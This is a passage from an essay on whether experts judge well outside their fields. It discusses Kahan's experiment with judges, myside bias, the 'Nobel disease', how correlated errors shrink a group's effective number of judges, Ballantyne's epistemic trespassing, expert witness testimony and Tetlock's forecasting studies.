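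Kahan and colleagues then estimated how much more likely people were to find a violation when that verdict suited their outlook than when it did not. The gaps in the table are in percentage points, with 95% margins of error.

| | Water containers | Leaked information | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 29 ± 9 | 16 ± 9 | 22 ± 6 |
| Law students | 8 ± 20 | 15 ± 18 | 12 ± 14 |
| Lawyers | −1 ± 22 | 5 ± 19 | 2 ± 14 |
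| Judges | −6 ± 20 | −5 ± 14 | −5 ± 12 |

The judges showed no sign of favouring their own side. They and the lawyers mostly agreed on the answers, although the wording of both laws was ambiguous. The margins of error are wide, so a small bias is still possible. Kahan and colleagues calculate that the judges' results fit the hypothesis of no bias 20 times better than a bias of 10 points, but only 2.7 times better than a bias of 5 points. The best guess is that the students were about half as biased as the public, but their results are too imprecise to say whether they were equally biased or not biased at all.

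The same people then rated how serious various risks were. The judges and lawyers divided by outlook on global warming, nuclear power and the legalisation of marijuana, as the public did, and neither legal practice nor experience as a judge meaningfully reduced the division.

The judges did not lack general reasoning ability. In an earlier study, state judges averaged 1.23 on a short test of whether people stop to question a tempting wrong answer, compared with about 0.65 for the public. Kahan and colleagues think the protection comes from something more like a chess master's store of patterns. Lawyers learn to see which features of a case matter, so they hardly attend to who left the water, but they have no such patterns for climate science.

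This is the best direct evidence that a person can judge fairly in one field and take sides in another, but its weakness is that it compares an experiment with a survey. In the legal experiment, Kahan and colleagues changed an irrelevant fact and observed the effect. In the survey, they asked people to rate risks. Those ratings depend partly on values, so a judge who thinks drug use is wrong may rate legalisation as a grave danger without having misread any evidence. Kahan and colleagues answer that the ratings closely track beliefs about facts, such as whether human activity is warming the planet. That answer is useful for global warming, where at least one side has the facts wrong, but it doesn't show how that side came to be wrong. An experiment with climate evidence would have been a better match for the legal cases.

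Intelligence doesn't seem to help either. In *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* (2013), Keith Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak review the evidence on myside bias, the tendency to judge evidence in favour of what one already thinks. In one of their experiments, American students read that a certain German car was eight times more likely than a typical family car to kill people in other cars, and 78% said that the United States should ban it. Other students read the same statistic about the Ford Explorer, an American car, and only 51% said that Germany should ban it. The statistic was real and described the Explorer. The gap was just as large among students who scored higher on cognitive ability. Those students were also no less biased on any of 15 other questions, such as whether second-hand smoke is harmful, which smokers were less inclined to believe.

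The participants were university students, so the range of ability was narrow, and the effect of ability might look larger in the whole population. Kahan's earlier work suggests that ability can make things worse, since the people who reason most carefully are the most divided on climate change. Researchers still disagree about whether ability does nothing or does harm, but neither side thinks it protects people.

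Stanovich and colleagues found, however, that intelligence does help when people are told to set their beliefs aside. For example, more intelligent students are better at seeing that "cigarettes are good for the health" follows from the premises that everything people smoke is good for the health and that people smoke cigarettes. They can put their own opinions aside, but rarely notice unprompted that they should. Being told to do so can't be all that protects judges, because Kahan and colleagues also told members of the public to imagine being judges, and this helped them little.

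If taking sides leads experts astray, their errors should appear on questions that have come to distinguish one group from another, and should lean the way the expert's group leans. How far a question is from the expert's field should matter less. Someone should also be able to guess the expert's opinions from their politics. If that works for ten factual questions in a row, all outside the expert's field, the person guessing learns very little from the expert's answers.

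### Rules for work only

Doyle's belief in fairies did little to signal political loyalty, so taking sides doesn't explain it well. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, offered another explanation in *Outside the Laboratory* (2007), an essay about the proverb that scientists are no wiser than anyone else outside the laboratory. Yudkowsky imagines an apprentice shepherd who has learned to count sheep but can't count the apples on a table. We would suspect that the apprentice had never understood counting. Yudkowsky says the same of a scientist who insists on controlled experiments at work but believes in a spirit world at home. He thinks such a scientist has learned the rules of evidence as workplace customs, like wearing a lab coat, without seeing why anyone who wants true beliefs has to follow them everywhere.

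Yudkowsky thinks the proverb is too pessimistic if taken literally, and his essay gives no figures for how often scientists lapse. He also infers too much from a lapse. Research on transfer shows that people can understand a principle and still fail to notice that it applies. The students who could follow an argument about cigarettes when told to ignore their beliefs understood what it means to ignore a belief. Some people who lapse need teaching, like the apprentice, but others only need a reminder.

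Scientists may be careful mainly because other people check their work. A chemist who publishes a careless result has to deal with referees, rivals who try to repeat the work, and instruments whose readings don't depend on what the chemist hoped for, but nobody checks what the chemist says in casual conversation. If this explanation is right, standards should drop wherever the checking stops, which can happen even inside a scientist's own field. Overclaiming, by contrast, should fade with distance from the field, and taking sides should follow politics.

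### The Nobel disease

Fame can free scientists from the usual checks on their work. Luc Montagnier shared the 2008 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine for the discovery of HIV. A year later he argued in a paper that heavily diluted DNA from bacteria and viruses gives off electromagnetic waves, and he went on to defend some of the claims of homeopathy. A journal he had founded and edited accepted the paper within two days. Louis Ignarro, who shared the 1998 prize, published a study in mice of a dietary supplement's ingredients without outside review, because members of the US National Academy of Sciences could do that in its journal. He did not mention that he was a paid consultant to the company that sold the supplement.

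Sceptics call this pattern the "Nobel disease". Besides Montagnier and Ignarro, Lilienfeld and colleagues list Pierre Curie, who attended seances; Richard Smalley, a chemist who declared that evolution could not have occurred; and Linus Pauling, who believed that vitamin C could cure cancer. One possible cause they suggest is a "guru complex", in which a famous scientist's followers accept whatever the scientist says and the scientist comes to feel immune to error. Another is narcissism, though they know of no systematic evidence that laureates are more narcissistic than other scientists. A third is an openness to strange ideas that helps scientists make discoveries but persists afterwards.

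No one has shown that laureates hold strange beliefs more often than other scientists do, as Lilienfeld and colleagues acknowledge. They claim only that a Nobel Prize doesn't make someone immune to such beliefs, and a few clear cases are enough to show that. In a Swedish commentary on an article the same four researchers wrote for *Skeptical Inquirer*, Hansson (2020) calculates that their cases make up 2.7% of laureates, which is not especially high given how common such ideas are in society. The 2.7% is probably too low, because it includes only laureates whose odd beliefs someone noticed and wrote down. But the odd beliefs of less famous people, such as an unknown chemist who takes up homeopathy, are recorded even less often.

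The list also mixes different kinds of cases. António Egas Moniz is on it for promoting lobotomy, which won him the Nobel Prize, and the physicist Julian Schwinger is on it for work on cold fusion, which is also physics. Neither strayed into a distant field. Age could explain some of the others. Hansson quotes the astronomer Martin Rees, who said that older scientists can become administrators, do mediocre work in their old field, or move into new fields they have not mastered, and that too many choose the last.

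A fair test would compare laureates with nominees of similar standing who never won, such as Dmitri Mendeleev, who devised the periodic table. Researchers could search both groups' writings and interviews equally thoroughly, and have people who don't know who won judge how odd each belief is. If fame is the cause, winners' beliefs should become odder than nominees' only after the prize. If the cause is old age, or the boldness that led to the discovery, the two groups' beliefs should be about equally odd.

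### How a hundred people can count as three

When people make different mistakes, they can catch each other's, so agreement among a hundred people with good records is much safer to rely on than the opinion of any one of them. But a community can cause its members to make the same mistakes.

A community that is accurate on one question can go wrong on another because of who joins and who stays. Suppose that a forecasting club has an excellent record on elections, and that nearly all of its members think humanity will never settle other planets. They may have reached this view by thinking it through in the club, or they may agree because the founder is known for the view, which makes people who share it more likely to join and people who don't more likely to leave. In the second case, the near-unanimity mostly reflects recruitment and is very little evidence about planets. The club's record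 on elections would be unaffected, because nobody joined or left over those. A survey of what members thought when they joined would help to tell the two explanations apart.

Members also rely on one another, which is sensible because nobody has time to look into everything. One member trusts a second who is known to be careful, and the second relied on a third. But if nineteen of twenty people got their opinion from the same essay, those nineteen opinions are copies of a single judgement. The original writer's doubts may also get lost as the opinion spreads, so that "this seems more likely than not" becomes "she showed that". One sign of copying is that many people make the same odd mistake. Scholars who compare old manuscripts use shared mistakes to work out which scribe copied from which.

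Agreement can also bring status. A member who dissents about next month's election gains respect if they turn out to be right, but one who dissents about the far future only annoys people, because no result will ever vindicate them. One reader commenting on *Outside the Laboratory* suggested that small groups which stay distinct for thousands of years have odd rules because the rules help keep the group together. On this view, a belief that outsiders find reasonable is a poor sign of membership, since anyone might hold it. This is only a conjecture, but an anonymous survey could test it. If members agree partly for status, their opinions should vary more in the survey than in public.

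The checks that keep a community accurate mostly work on factual questions. A laboratory can repeat an experiment, and someone who loses a bet has to pay, but both checks need an event that will happen or can be made to happen again. Open criticism also works on other questions, because a critic can point out a contradiction in someone's ethics as easily as in their chemistry. But a critic can't do much about a view that is consistent and wrong, and even professional philosophers' verdicts on moral cases can depend on the order in which they hear the cases. So a community can earn a reputation for accuracy on questions where it gets checked and be trusted equally on questions where it doesn't. The warning sign is that its members are as confident about untestable claims as about testable ones.

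Some arithmetic shows how much shared error matters. Suppose that *n* judges each estimate some quantity, that each judge's error has variance σ² (a measure of how far the errors typically spread), and that the errors of any two judges have correlation *r*. If *r* is 0 their errors are unrelated, and if *r* is 1 they all make the same error. The variance of the average of their estimates is

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\left[n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)r\sigma^2\right] = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1+(n-1)r\right]$$

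The first term in the brackets comes from each judge's own error, and the second from the *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs of different judges. If there were *m* independent judges, the variance of their average would be σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the group is worth:

$$m = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

With 100 judges and *r* = 0.3, this is 100/30.7, or about 3.3.

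| Judges | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.05 | *r* = 0.3 | *r* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 6.9 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 100 | 16.8 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 19.6 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

A group of judges whose errors correlate at *r* is never worth more than 1/*r* independent judges, however large it is. At *r* = 0.3, going from 100 judges to 1,000 adds less than a tenth of an independent judge. Adding one equally accurate outsider whose errors are unrelated to theirs adds a whole one. So anyone who already knows what the club thinks about other planets does better to ask one well-informed outsider before asking the other members.

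Each judge's error can be split into a part that all the judges share, perhaps because they have read the same books, and a part that is the judge's own. *r* is the fraction of the variance that comes from the shared part. Averaging cancels out the separate parts but not the shared part. Averaging a hundred independent judges would cut the typical error by 90%, but at *r* = 0.3 it would cut the error by only about 45%.

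The formula assumes that all the judges are equally good and equally correlated, which is not true of any real community. It also applies to shared errors, not shared opinions. Astronomers agree about the time of tomorrow's sunrise because they are all right, so their agreement is no reason to count them as only a few independent judges.

Researchers can measure *r* on settled questions by comparing people's errors. On an untestable claim nobody knows the errors, so researchers have to guess *r* from how the members came to their opinions. It can also differ greatly between questions within the same group. The forecasting club might have *r* = 0.05 on elections, where members follow different polls and argue about them, and 0.6 on the far future, where they have all read the same three books. A hundred members would then be worth about 17 independent judges on the first question and fewer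 than two on the second, and the club's excellent record on elections would not reveal the difference.

### Habits that might carry over

Some habits of good judgement apply in any field. Asking what one would expect to see if one were wrong makes as much sense about fairies as about chemistry, and a person who really had this habit would be less prone to most of the errors in this section.

There is some evidence that people can learn such habits. Lilienfeld and colleagues cite studies in which students learned that larger samples give steadier estimates, then applied this to many kinds of everyday problems. They also cite work suggesting that teaching people to "consider the opposite" somewhat reduces bias across several tasks. They add that one obstacle, as with transfer generally, is noticing when a habit applies.

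Kahan's law students are evidence for the other side. They probably had some protection from bias in the legal cases, but they divided over risks like everyone else. They had been learning to argue both sides of a question, which is about as close as professional training gets to "consider the opposite." Perhaps that training needs more time to carry over to other questions, or perhaps it only improves legal reasoning.

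Most of the evidence for general habits comes from tests in which people could easily guess what the researchers wanted. A better test would train half of a large group to consider the opposite. Some weeks later, everyone would take an apparently unrelated survey that included the question about the dangerous car, which would be German for some people and American for others. Stanovich and colleagues found a gap of 27 percentage points between the two versions. If the habit carries over, the gap should be smaller among the trained people, even without a reminder.

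In a second test, researchers could give judges a dispute about climate science, with evidence, and ask them to rule on it as if in court, while varying which side the evidence favours. If the judges ruled fairly, their impartiality would be a general skill, and they would lack only the cue to use it outside the law. If they still divided by outlook, the skill would be limited to reading statutes.

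## When experts may judge outside their field

Linus Pauling won two Nobel Prizes, one for chemistry and one for campaigning against atomic weapons. He later claimed that very large doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure the common cold. Medical researchers ran studies, found no such effects and dismissed him as a crank, and Pauling accused them of fraud and careless science. Ballantyne uses Pauling as a leading example of epistemic trespassing, which is judging a question in a field where one lacks the evidence or skills of its experts.

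Pauling was wrong about vitamin C, but on Ballantyne's view he would have been at fault even if he had been right, because an expert who trespasses on another field and turns out to be right is merely lucky.

### The argument

Ballantyne treats a field as a set of questions, which can be much narrower than a university subject. A field's experts have the evidence and skill to answer its questions "reliably or responsibly". Some questions belong to several fields at once. Finding out what caused the mass extinction that killed the dinosaurs, for example, takes evidence and techniques from palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. Ballantyne calls such questions "hybridized" and thinks they are very common. They include some that seem to belong to a single field. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* points out that an expert on how viruses evolve will typically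 not be competent to say whether the benefits of a lockdown outweigh its costs.

An expert from one field who answers a hybridized question alone must be missing some of the evidence, some of the skills, or both. Experts who realise this learn that they reached their answer unreliably, though they learn nothing new about the question itself. Ballantyne concludes that they have a reason to lower their confidence, unless they also have good reason to think that nothing has gone wrong in this case. He calls this second reason a defence.

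One objection is that evidence can be relevant without being necessary. Ballantyne imagines a mechanic with two fairly reliable tests for an engine fault, one that takes five minutes and one that takes hours. After the quick test, the mechanic can reasonably skip the slow one. Ballantyne replies that trespassers are in a worse position, because anyone who knows that a question is hybridized has reason to doubt that one field's resources are enough. This is true, but largely because of how he defines hybridized questions, and in practice people will disagree about whether a question is hybridized.

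It is also not obvious that missing evidence should lower anyone's confidence. Suppose that a historian concludes from old documents that a skeleton is 80% likely to be a certain bishop's, and that a geneticist is about to run a decisive DNA test. The historian should expect the test to say yes with a probability of 80%. A yes would raise the historian's probability to 100% and a no would cut it to zero, and the average of these is

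$$0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0 = 0.8$$

which is where the historian started. The mere existence of the test is no reason to change the figure.

But a historian who said 99% would be offering odds of 99 to 1 that the geneticist will agree. If DNA tests have confirmed only six in ten identifications of this kind, the historian should say 60%. So a confident answer to a hybridized question includes a prediction about what the other field's evidence will show, and trespassers seldom have good grounds for that prediction. This version of the principle also gives some idea of how far to lower one's confidence, which Ballantyne leaves open.

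The debate about free will shows how hard the principle is to follow. From the 1950s to the 1980s, philosophers mostly treated free will as a conceptual puzzle to solve with definitions and thought experiments. Then neuroscientists and psychologists joined in, and some announced that free will is an illusion. A philosopher who confidently says we are free is now guessing what brain research will find, and a neuroscientist who says we are not is relying on a guess about what "free" means.

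Ballantyne recommends either of two responses. One is to become an expert in both fields. The philosopher Al Mele learned enough of the science to see how it bears on free will, but few other philosophers or scientists have done the same. The other is to give confident answers only to narrower questions, such as whether people could be free if earlier events determine everything they do. But this can still require outside expertise, because that question depends partly on what a law of nature is, which is a matter for philosophers of science. Speaking conditionally is safer, since a philosopher can say what would follow if the neuroscientists were right and leave it to them to show that they are.

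### Three defences

The first defence is that the other field has nothing relevant to offer. Ballantyne's example is astrology. He admits that astrologers have evidence and skills that he lacks, but he thinks their methods can't establish their claims, so he feels justified in rejecting those claims. This seems right, and the defence is easy to use here partly because people can check whether horoscopes come true without learning to cast them. It is harder to use against a field whose claims outsiders can't check. It is also easy to abuse, since a creationist can make the same argument about evolutionary biology just as sincerely.

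Ballantyne thinks experts are too quick to dismiss fields they don't work in. Many philosophers in other specialities have told him that the Gettier problem, a famous puzzle about what knowledge is, was a complete waste of time. To show that a field is worthless, an expert usually has to study it or rely on people who know it well, and an expert who studies it for long enough is no longer a trespasser. In most debates that involve several fields, the evidence points in more than one direction, so experts usually can't justify ignoring another field by saying its evidence could only support their view. A philosopher who denies free will might argue this way, thinking that science can only take freedom away.

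The second defence is that evidence from the expert's own field settles the question. Suppose a chemist samples the lowest layer of paint in a supposed Vermeer and finds titanium white, a pigment first sold around 1920. Vermeer died in 1675. The chemist can conclude that the painting is a fake without knowing anything about brushwork, and an art historian's knowledge of brushwork couldn't overturn that conclusion.

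Ballantyne thinks such cases are rare in live debates, because conclusive evidence would normally have ended the debate. People who believe they have it should be able to explain why others are still arguing. The chemist can do this easily if nobody had taken a sample before. Pauling's explanation was that the doctors were careless or dishonest, which is possible, but someone who couldn't accept being wrong would say the same thing.

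Ballantyne expects the third defence, that one's skills transfer, to be among the most popular. Richard Dawkins, the evolutionary biologist who writes against religion, has suggested that he can't see what expertise philosophers of religion could have that scientists lack. Skills do sometimes transfer. In 1991 the psychologist Samuel Wineburg gave historians and American high school students a set of fragmentary, inconsistent documents about the Battle of Lexington, which began the American Revolution. The historians asked who had written each document and why, and they did better than the students, even though some of them had no training in American history. The specialists in American history did best. The skill of reading sources carried over from one period to another, but it did not fully make up for a lack of specialist knowledge.

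Because of experiments on transfer, Ballantyne doubts that skills often carry over much further than that. Skills can also transfer when they shouldn't. When researchers told middle school students that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was, about three quarters gave a number. One student who answered 36 said the question was easy because he only had to add.

Trespassers also have trouble knowing whether their skills have transferred, because they have no track record in the new field. Ballantyne compares them to a classical pianist who has never studied jazz but claims to play it like Oscar Peterson. It would be sensible to ask the pianist to play before accepting the claim. General advice such as "consider both sides" is little use to someone who doesn't know what the experts on either side have found. Even someone whose skills transfer perfectly still lacks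 the other field's evidence. Pauling presumably understood the chemistry of vitamin C better than most doctors did, but learning whether it shortens colds requires comparing people who take it with people who don't.

### Neighbours

Ballantyne's argument applies better to an astrophysicist judging philosophy than to an expert judging a neighbouring field. Suppose researchers test a drug, compare thirty subgroups of patients, and announce that it works in one of them. A statistician who knows no medicine can see that, with the usual 5% threshold, a useless drug will appear to work in one or two of thirty subgroups by chance. But the same statistician would lack the expertise to judge whether a two-point fall on a pain scale is too small to matter to patients.

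Some philosophers think justified crossings like the first are the normal case. Experts in adjoining fields, such as the different specialists on a hospital ward, know enough to catch one another's mistakes, so on this view we should welcome an outsider's objection by default. Ballantyne could reply that the statistician isn't trespassing, because the question about subgroups is a statistical one. That seems fair, but it means we can't tell from a person's job title whether they have trespassed. We have to ask what it takes to judge each claim.

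Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, also think that outsiders have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers admit. They add that a justified outsider must also know how and to whom to defer, which means taking the experts' opinions and the state of their debates very seriously. A failure to defer may explain Pauling's errors better than a lack of skill does. It was reasonable for a great chemist to wonder whether vitamin C did more than doctors thought. His worse mistake came later, when medical researchers tested the idea and he responded by attacking them.

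Ballantyne ends up close to this position. He suspects that people have to trespass to answer most important questions, and suggests that they never do it alone. If a colleague from the other field thinks the answer sounds right, the trespasser has something like an "easement", the legal right to cross another person's land. How much the colleague's approval counts depends on who the colleague is. People tend to ask friends, who may approve out of politeness. Someone who can't judge a field may also be unable to tell which of its members are typical, a problem every novice has when choosing between experts.

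### Who draws the boundary?

In *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, on the blog Noahpinion, the economics writer Noah Smith objects that Ballantyne never says who decides which experts a field belongs to, which we must know to identify trespassers. Dawkins no longer does biology, and religion had been his main focus for at least a decade when Smith was writing, so Smith asks why he doesn't count as a scholar of religion. Ballantyne says that philosophers of religion, including the atheists, accuse Dawkins of attacking straw men. But clergy and sociologists study religion too, and several readers told Smith that many scholars of religious studies regard the philosophers as trespassers.

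Smith's larger worry is "squatting", in which a group takes over a subject by agreeing to treat one another as its experts. He says that supporters of string theory repeatedly and wrongly promised to make it testable, and that a school of macroeconomists won Nobel Prizes for models that bore little resemblance to reality. Members of both groups would dispute this. But Smith is right that some fields are easier to check than others. Chemists can produce results and tell other people how to repeat them, while literature, religion and philosophy have nothing comparable.

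Untestable questions are a serious problem for Ballantyne's definition of an expert. Nobody can show that anyone answers questions about free will reliably, so a philosopher can only qualify as an expert on free will by answering responsibly. But other philosophers largely decide what counts as responsible, and their authority is in question too.

Disputes over boundaries also affect practical decisions. Kidney specialists chaired the panels that worked on Canada's breast screening guidelines in 2011 and 2018, and the members included no breast surgeon, radiologist or oncologist. Such specialists could contribute mainly through an emailed form. *How Did CNBSS Influence Guidelines for So Long*, an article about a Canadian screening study, treats this as a sign of epistemic trespassing. It may have been, but whether routine scans save lives depends largely on evidence from large trials, and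 a kidney specialist who is good at reading trials could judge that better than a surgeon who isn't. Radiologists know what a scan can show, but they also earn their living from scans. The question is hybridized, meaning that it draws on several fields, so a panel made up of any one of these groups would be trespassing on another field.

Smith also argues that Ballantyne ignores the benefits of trespassing. The mathematician John von Neumann made important contributions to economics, and the brewer W. S. Gosset made important contributions to statistics. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the journalist Zeynep Tufekci argued that masks were useful, against the guidance of the health authorities, who later adopted her view. *Friend or Foe?* (2024) similarly argues that some of the great discoveries in science depended on trespassers. These examples show that outsiders can succeed, but not how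 often. Von Neumann and Pauling are famous cases because of how their work outside their fields turned out, and nobody has counted the mathematicians whose economic theories failed.

The evidence that outsiders have fresh ideas is slightly more systematic. Smith quotes researchers who asked hundreds of roofers, carpenters and inline skaters how to get people to wear uncomfortable safety gear. Each group thought of more novel solutions for the other groups than for itself. But a novel idea may well be wrong, so this is a reason to let outsiders make suggestions, not to believe them. Von Neumann's readers didn't need to trust him because they could check his proofs, but readers can't check an untestable claim that way.

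### Looking into it, believing it and saying it in public

Looking into a question outside one's field requires very little justification. Ballantyne thinks it can be appropriate even for people who shouldn't hold a confident opinion about the answer. It might waste their time and some of the experts' time, but it is also how Mele learned the neuroscience. Suggesting ideas to collaborators is nearly as harmless. *Trespassing Testimony in Scientific Collaboration* (2023) argues that scientists who make claims outside their expertise can seriously hamper a joint project, but don't always, and may even help it. Presumably it helps that collaborators usually know who is an expert in what.

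A confident belief has to meet the higher standard in Ballantyne's principle, but the principle only works for people who recognise that they are trespassing. Ballantyne predicts that many won't, because people who don't know enough to answer a question well usually don't know enough to see that they have answered it badly.

Public statements need an even stricter standard, because other people rely on them. *What's wrong with epistemic trespassing?* (2021) argues that trespassing is wrong because it abuses expert authority and neglects how vulnerable novices are, whether or not the trespasser notices. This explains why Pauling's campaign for vitamin C was worse than a private belief in it would have been. His two Nobel Prizes gave cancer patients a reason to trust him, though the prizes had nothing to do with treating cancer.

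The philosopher Mikkel Gerken has proposed that experts who speak outside their field should say they aren't experts on the subject when listeners are likely to assume they are. One of his examples is a meteorologist who goes on the local news to discuss global warming and then gets a question about marine life. She can answer it if she first says that it's outside her field. The guideline depends on what the audience is likely to think, so it can apply to people who never claimed to be experts. *Pseudoexpertise* notes that the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson doesn't claim to be an expert in philosophy when he comments on it. Viewers may still give his opinion extra weight because he is a famous scientist.

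Satta (2022) argues in *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony* that a disclaimer is not enough in court. In 1988 Curtis Weeks, a Texas prisoner with HIV, said he was going to take somebody with him and spat twice in a guard's face. The state prosecuted him for attempted murder, which in Texas requires an act that could have caused death. Saliva does not transmit HIV, but the jury heard four "experts on HIV" who disagreed about whether it does.

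| Witness | Background | Testimony |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Dowell, for the prosecution | Infectious diseases physician | The chance of infection from spitting was "low but certainly not zero" |
| Paul Cameron, for the prosecution | Psychologist who had read about HIV | Most experts accepted about ten cases of transmission through saliva |
| Lorraine Day, for the prosecution | Orthopaedic surgeon who had researched AIDS on her own | There were documented cases |
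| Richard Pollard, for the defence | Infectious diseases specialist who ran a research programme on HIV | He knew of no case, and the virus in saliva was inactive |

The jury convicted Weeks. An appeal court upheld the verdict because the jury had chosen to believe the witnesses who said saliva could transmit the virus.

Satta thinks the judge should have barred Cameron and Day from testifying, and that expert witnesses should not make claims outside their field that normally only a qualified expert may make. Jurors who listen to hours of evidence may forget which statements a disclaimer covered. Jurors who know that the rules admit only qualified experts on technical matters can also reasonably infer that any witness the judge allows to speak on them is qualified. This argument is convincing, but Satta's rule might not have saved Weeks, because Dowell met the standard and also told the jury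 that infection was possible.

American federal judges already decide which expert testimony to admit, as the National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025) explains. Some judges are strict. According to FTI Consulting's *Why Highly Specialized Experts May Risk Exclusion at Trial* (2026), courts have recently found accomplished doctors and engineers unqualified to give opinions on questions just outside their specialities. Satta warns that if courts are too strict, many people will struggle to find an expert who can testify for them.

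Outside a courtroom, there is usually no judge to rule on who may speak, so listeners have to decide how much to believe each outsider. Ballantyne's principle and Gerken's guideline don't help much with this. Tufekci was outside her field when she recommended masks, and so were many of the people who said that the virus was nothing to worry about. Even if they had all lowered their confidence and added a disclaimer, listeners would have been no better at telling them apart. To do that, listeners need some evidence of how reliable each person is on questions outside their training.

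## Whether there is a general ability to judge well

If some people judge well on almost any subject, a good record on elections is a reason to listen to the same person about masks. Psychologists have looked for such people mostly by scoring forecasts, because a forecasting contest can cover dozens of subjects and the outcomes show who was right. The first large study recruited specialists and found that their specialities hardly improved their forecasts.

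### Specialists on their own subject

Philip Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports the results of his forecasting study, which ran from 1984 to 2004. He collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, *Forecasting Tournaments*, 2014). The experts typically had a doctorate and averaged twelve years' experience, according to Collins's summary of the book, also titled *Expert Political Judgment*. For each question, Tetlock offered three possible outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. The experts rated the likelihood of each outcome from 0 to 10.

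On average, the experts did barely better than someone who gives every outcome a one-third chance, though they beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates. Gardner and Tetlock (2011) report in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* that the experts lost narrowly to a crude rule that always predicts more of the same, and that formal statistical models beat everybody.

Experts who forecast in their own area were no more accurate than experts who forecast outside it, but they were more confident. Years of experience didn't improve accuracy either. Gardner and Tetlock think that knowledge stops improving political forecasts at around the level of an attentive reader of *The Economist*, and that a doctorate or a Nobel Prize adds almost nothing after that. If so, outsiders who follow the news already have most of the knowledge that helps with these forecasts. This can't be true of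 every field, since an intensive care nurse would be much better at spotting an infected newborn than an attentive reader of medical news.

The better experts differed from the worse ones in how they thought. Tetlock called some of them "hedgehogs", who know one big thing and apply it everywhere, and others "foxes", who know many small things and combine them, terms he took from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs were more likely to call an event certain or impossible, and they were more likely to say "moreover" than "however". They did worse than chance. Foxes did better than chance, and sometimes better than the crude rule, though not by much.

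Foxes were also more willing to change their minds. Tetlock calculated how much each expert should have changed their estimate after a surprising result, given the odds they had stated beforehand. Foxes made about 59% of that change and hedgehogs 19%. If a surprise should have cut a probability from 80% to 30%, a typical fox would have gone down to about 50% and a typical hedgehog to about 70%.

Readiness to change one's mind isn't tied to any subject, so this is some evidence for a general ability. But it is a correlation among people who all forecast politics and economics, and the two groups overlapped.

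### What the chimpanzee joke leaves out

Tetlock's study became famous for the joke that the average expert is about as accurate as a dart-throwing chimpanzee. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock says that Michael Gove, a British politician, cited the book during the Brexit debate to support his claim that the country had had enough of experts. Tetlock used the joke himself for a while, but he and Gardner call the conclusion people drew from it, that all expert forecasts are useless, "nonsense". The average expert did little better than guessing on many, but not all, of his questions.

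Tetlock describes the main finding as overconfidence. When experts were 90% sure that something would happen, it happened about 70% of the time. Suppose an expert does this on a series of yes-or-no questions. The expert's average Brier score will be

$$0.7 \times (0.9-1)^2 + 0.3 \times (0.9-0)^2 = 0.007 + 0.243 = 0.25$$

which is exactly what someone gets by always saying 50%. The expert knows enough to be right seven times in ten, and would have scored 0.21 by saying 70%, but the overconfidence cancels out all of that knowledge. (Tetlock's own questions had three outcomes, so the figures there would be different.) A score no better than chance therefore doesn't show that the experts knew nothing.

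The economist Bryan Caplan thinks the questions were unfair. He pointed out on the blog Econlib (2005) that Tetlock deliberately avoided questions that would strike experts as dumb, which tend to be the ones on which a field has reached a consensus. The study therefore shows that experts are overconfident about controversial matters, not that they are wrong about their core findings. Caplan later complained on Econlib (2007) that the questions were "too hard for experts, and too easy for chimps". The second half makes sense given the format, because someone who guesses among three sensible ranges for economic growth has already learned from the question that growth won't be 40%. If Tetlock had simply asked for a figure, a random guesser would have done far worse than an economist.

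Caplan's argument is a good defence of experts, but it gives little support to those who want to be believed on disputed questions. People most need to choose whom to trust on these questions, where a specialist in politics seems to have little advantage over a well-read outsider.

### The Good Judgment Project

Tetlock's experts had little reason to try hard, since he had promised them anonymity and there was no prize. The IARPA tournament that began in 2011 was a real competition between five research programmes, and Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, won it. The first two years had more than 200 questions, on subjects from oil prices to clashes in the East China Sea and changes of leader in Zimbabwe. The project's best method of combining forecasts was on the right side of 50% for 86.2% of daily forecasts. It beat the plain average of a control group, who worked alone and untrained,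 by 60%. Tetlock and colleagues credit the statistical formula for combining forecasts with a gain of about 35%, and better recruits, training and teamwork with about 10% each.

*The psychology of intelligence analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) examined more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people on 199 events and found that individual skill was surprisingly consistent over time. People who scored higher on intelligence, political knowledge and open-mindedness forecast better. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6 to 11%, and that ability and practice made largely separate contributions.

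Each year the project took the top 2% of its forecasters, called them superforecasters and put them in elite teams. Some experts the project consulted predicted that they would fall back toward the average the next year, as they should have if they had only been lucky. They didn't, and by several measures they improved. That is strong evidence of skill, but weaker evidence of how much skill they had when they were picked, because the project had also given them better teammates and a flattering title. Tetlock and colleagues ask how ordinary forecasters would have done with similar encouragement.

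The superforecasters probably had something useful to contribute on most of the questions, rather than only on a few subjects that came up every year. Keeping the same rank two years running doesn't prove this, since a person could do that by always knowing a lot about oil and little about Zimbabwe. But the superforecasters included pharmacists, photographers, lawyers and mathematicians, and the questions ranged too widely for anyone to be a specialist in all of them. All the questions concerned current affairs, though, and people could research any of them by reading the news.

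### Thirty per cent better than the analysts?

*How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) repeats the popular claim that superforecasters beat American intelligence analysts, who had access to secret information, by 30%. It cites a comparison by Goldstein and others, but that comparison did not find this, according to *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), a review by technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and the research consultancy Arb.

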